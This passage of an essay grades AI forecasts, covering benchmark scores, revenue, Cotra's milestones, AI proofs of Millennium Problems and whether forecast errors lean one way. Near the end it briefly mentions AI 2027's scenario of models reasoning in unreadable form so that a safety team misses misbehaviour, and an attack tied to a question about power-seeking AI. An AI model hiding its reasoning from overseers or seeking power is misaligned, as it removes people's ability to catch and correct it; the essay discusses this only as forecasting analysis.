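| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
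| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five tests, underestimated two and overestimated one. Some had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench, because such scores suggest that a model could carry out real attacks. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to "high", which it did.

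Most of the forecasters worked in AI or followed it closely, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so a year of results couldn't show which group was right about the longer term. The first group had, however, generally forecast higher benchmark scores.

The State of AI Report's forecasts have produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, but their accuracy varies by subject. With half credit for partial hits, the forecasts from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on what the industry would do and 63% on research, but only 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics had just four forecasts each, so the difference could easily be luck. If it is real, people who build scenario trees should be less confident about branches that depend on corporate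 spending than about those that depend on capability.

The report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade because nobody had found a good use for them, but investors kept funding them. This was, by its own account, its worst recent miss. It also predicted in 2023 that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but that took longer. Many of its forecasts concern unusual events, so being right about half the time is better than it sounds.

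Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AI could match human researchers by 2027 and that the US government would take over its development. A scorecard published two years later rated three of its eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The three predictions on track were about growth in computing power and better algorithms, growth in investment, and AI outperforming college graduates at office work.

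The essay's one wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fall far behind proprietary ones. In mid-2026 the best downloadable models were about three to six months behind. The scorecard's author thinks this weakens the essay's policy advice, because restricting access to American models can't keep an ability from other countries for long if they can download something similar a few months later. One reader replied that the very best models are still proprietary, which is true and supports a narrower version of the claim. The author said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change the grade.

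This scorecard's assessment of AI revenue soon went out of date. It put revenue well behind the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year, with OpenAI and Anthropic together earning roughly $45 billion in the spring. According to Todd, the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, made her forecasts for 2026 in a form that is easier to score. In January she named two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She checked these forecasts in mid-August.

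| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
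| Designing games | Make a simple story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the table supports this only moderately. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August it had managed three of the easier ones and perhaps one of the harder ones. Her forecast looks good, though ten related tasks are weak evidence.

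Another of her January forecasts failed quickly. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, written in March, she looked at 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

### The proofs nobody expected

The largest underestimates concern mathematics. The Millennium Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, in September and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in November.

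Other forecasts had been even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should still happen one time in 20, so this result alone doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless. But there were warning signs. In August 2025 Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. Todd had assumed that finding a new idea would be much harder for AI than solving a difficult problem with a known answer.

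A tree drawn in early 2026 would probably not have had a separate branch for an AI proof of a Millennium Problem, because the probability of such a proof was below the 10% threshold that McCaslin and colleagues used. A residual branch for "AI makes a major discovery that experts don't expect this year" could have included it, and would have warranted a higher probability than any single discovery.

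### Whether errors run in one direction

Todd argues that over the previous 18 months almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress. He says superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were somewhat closer. For example, most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April.

He gives two reasons for his own early mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as similar to a rise from 2% to 4%, when a steady trend would have doubled both scores.

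Company leaders made the opposite mistake and predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known public predictions by September and found one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The other four were too early, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are more likely than most to be exaggerated. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly off, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

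These records partly reflect the forecasters' incentives and experience. Chief executives attract attention and investment by predicting early dates, while superforecasters have learned from other subjects that dramatic change is usually slow. *AI 2027* also described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts, so progress at 75% of the scenario's pace may still be faster than some of them expected.

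Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's revenue and its progress in mathematics and hacking, but they have more often overestimated how quickly people and institutions would respond. Respondents to the survey for 2025 expected three times as much public concern about technology as there was. *AI 2027* made its biggest error on a similar question, and China's government did not reorganise its AI industry in mid-2026 as the scenario said it would. These errors fit the complaint that AI scenarios pay too little attention to society, although *AI 2027* did include a social response and expected it too soon.

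Most of these misses have one cause, the faster trend that began in 2024, so they are closer to a single surprise than to 20 separate ones. That makes them weak evidence for moving every capability forecast earlier. Earlier forecasts had no such bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at a survey in which 352 AI experts had predicted 32 milestones, and judged the predictions "just right" overall. Alexander also reports that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI.

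An author who wants to correct for recent errors could widen the range and give the fast branch somewhat more probability than the trend line implies, as in the example tree, where it gets 25%. Shifting the whole forecast would help only if the next surprise is in the same direction as the last.

### Testing the fork

Almost all of these grades concern a single line of events. Every prediction in *AI 2027* that anyone has scored belongs to the trunk, which both endings share. Even a perfect score on revenue and benchmarks would not show whether a vote to slow down in October 2027 would save humanity. The survey, the State of AI Report and Cotra's ten tasks contain no conditional forecasts to test.

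If events have matched a scenario's trunk well so far, the world is more likely to reach its fork. If AI had shown no sign of speeding up AI research by late 2026, readers could have stopped worrying about Agent-4 for a while. METR's report on Anthropic makes such a speedup more believable, but it can't show what a committee would decide or what would follow.

An earlier split could provide a test soon. In March 2027, the story's models begin to reason in a form that people can't read. If companies keep their models' reasoning readable through 2027, a grader could check whether those companies catch more misbehaviour than the story's safety team did. The comparison would still be with a story, because nobody would observe the other branch.

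The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's response arguably met the conditions of the question about power-seeking AI in the conditional trees study. The Forecasting Research Institute could therefore ask the same people for new estimates of extinction risk now instead of waiting until 2030, and compare the change with the one they said they would make. They have seen a lot of other news since, so the institute would also have to ask how much of the change was due to the attack.
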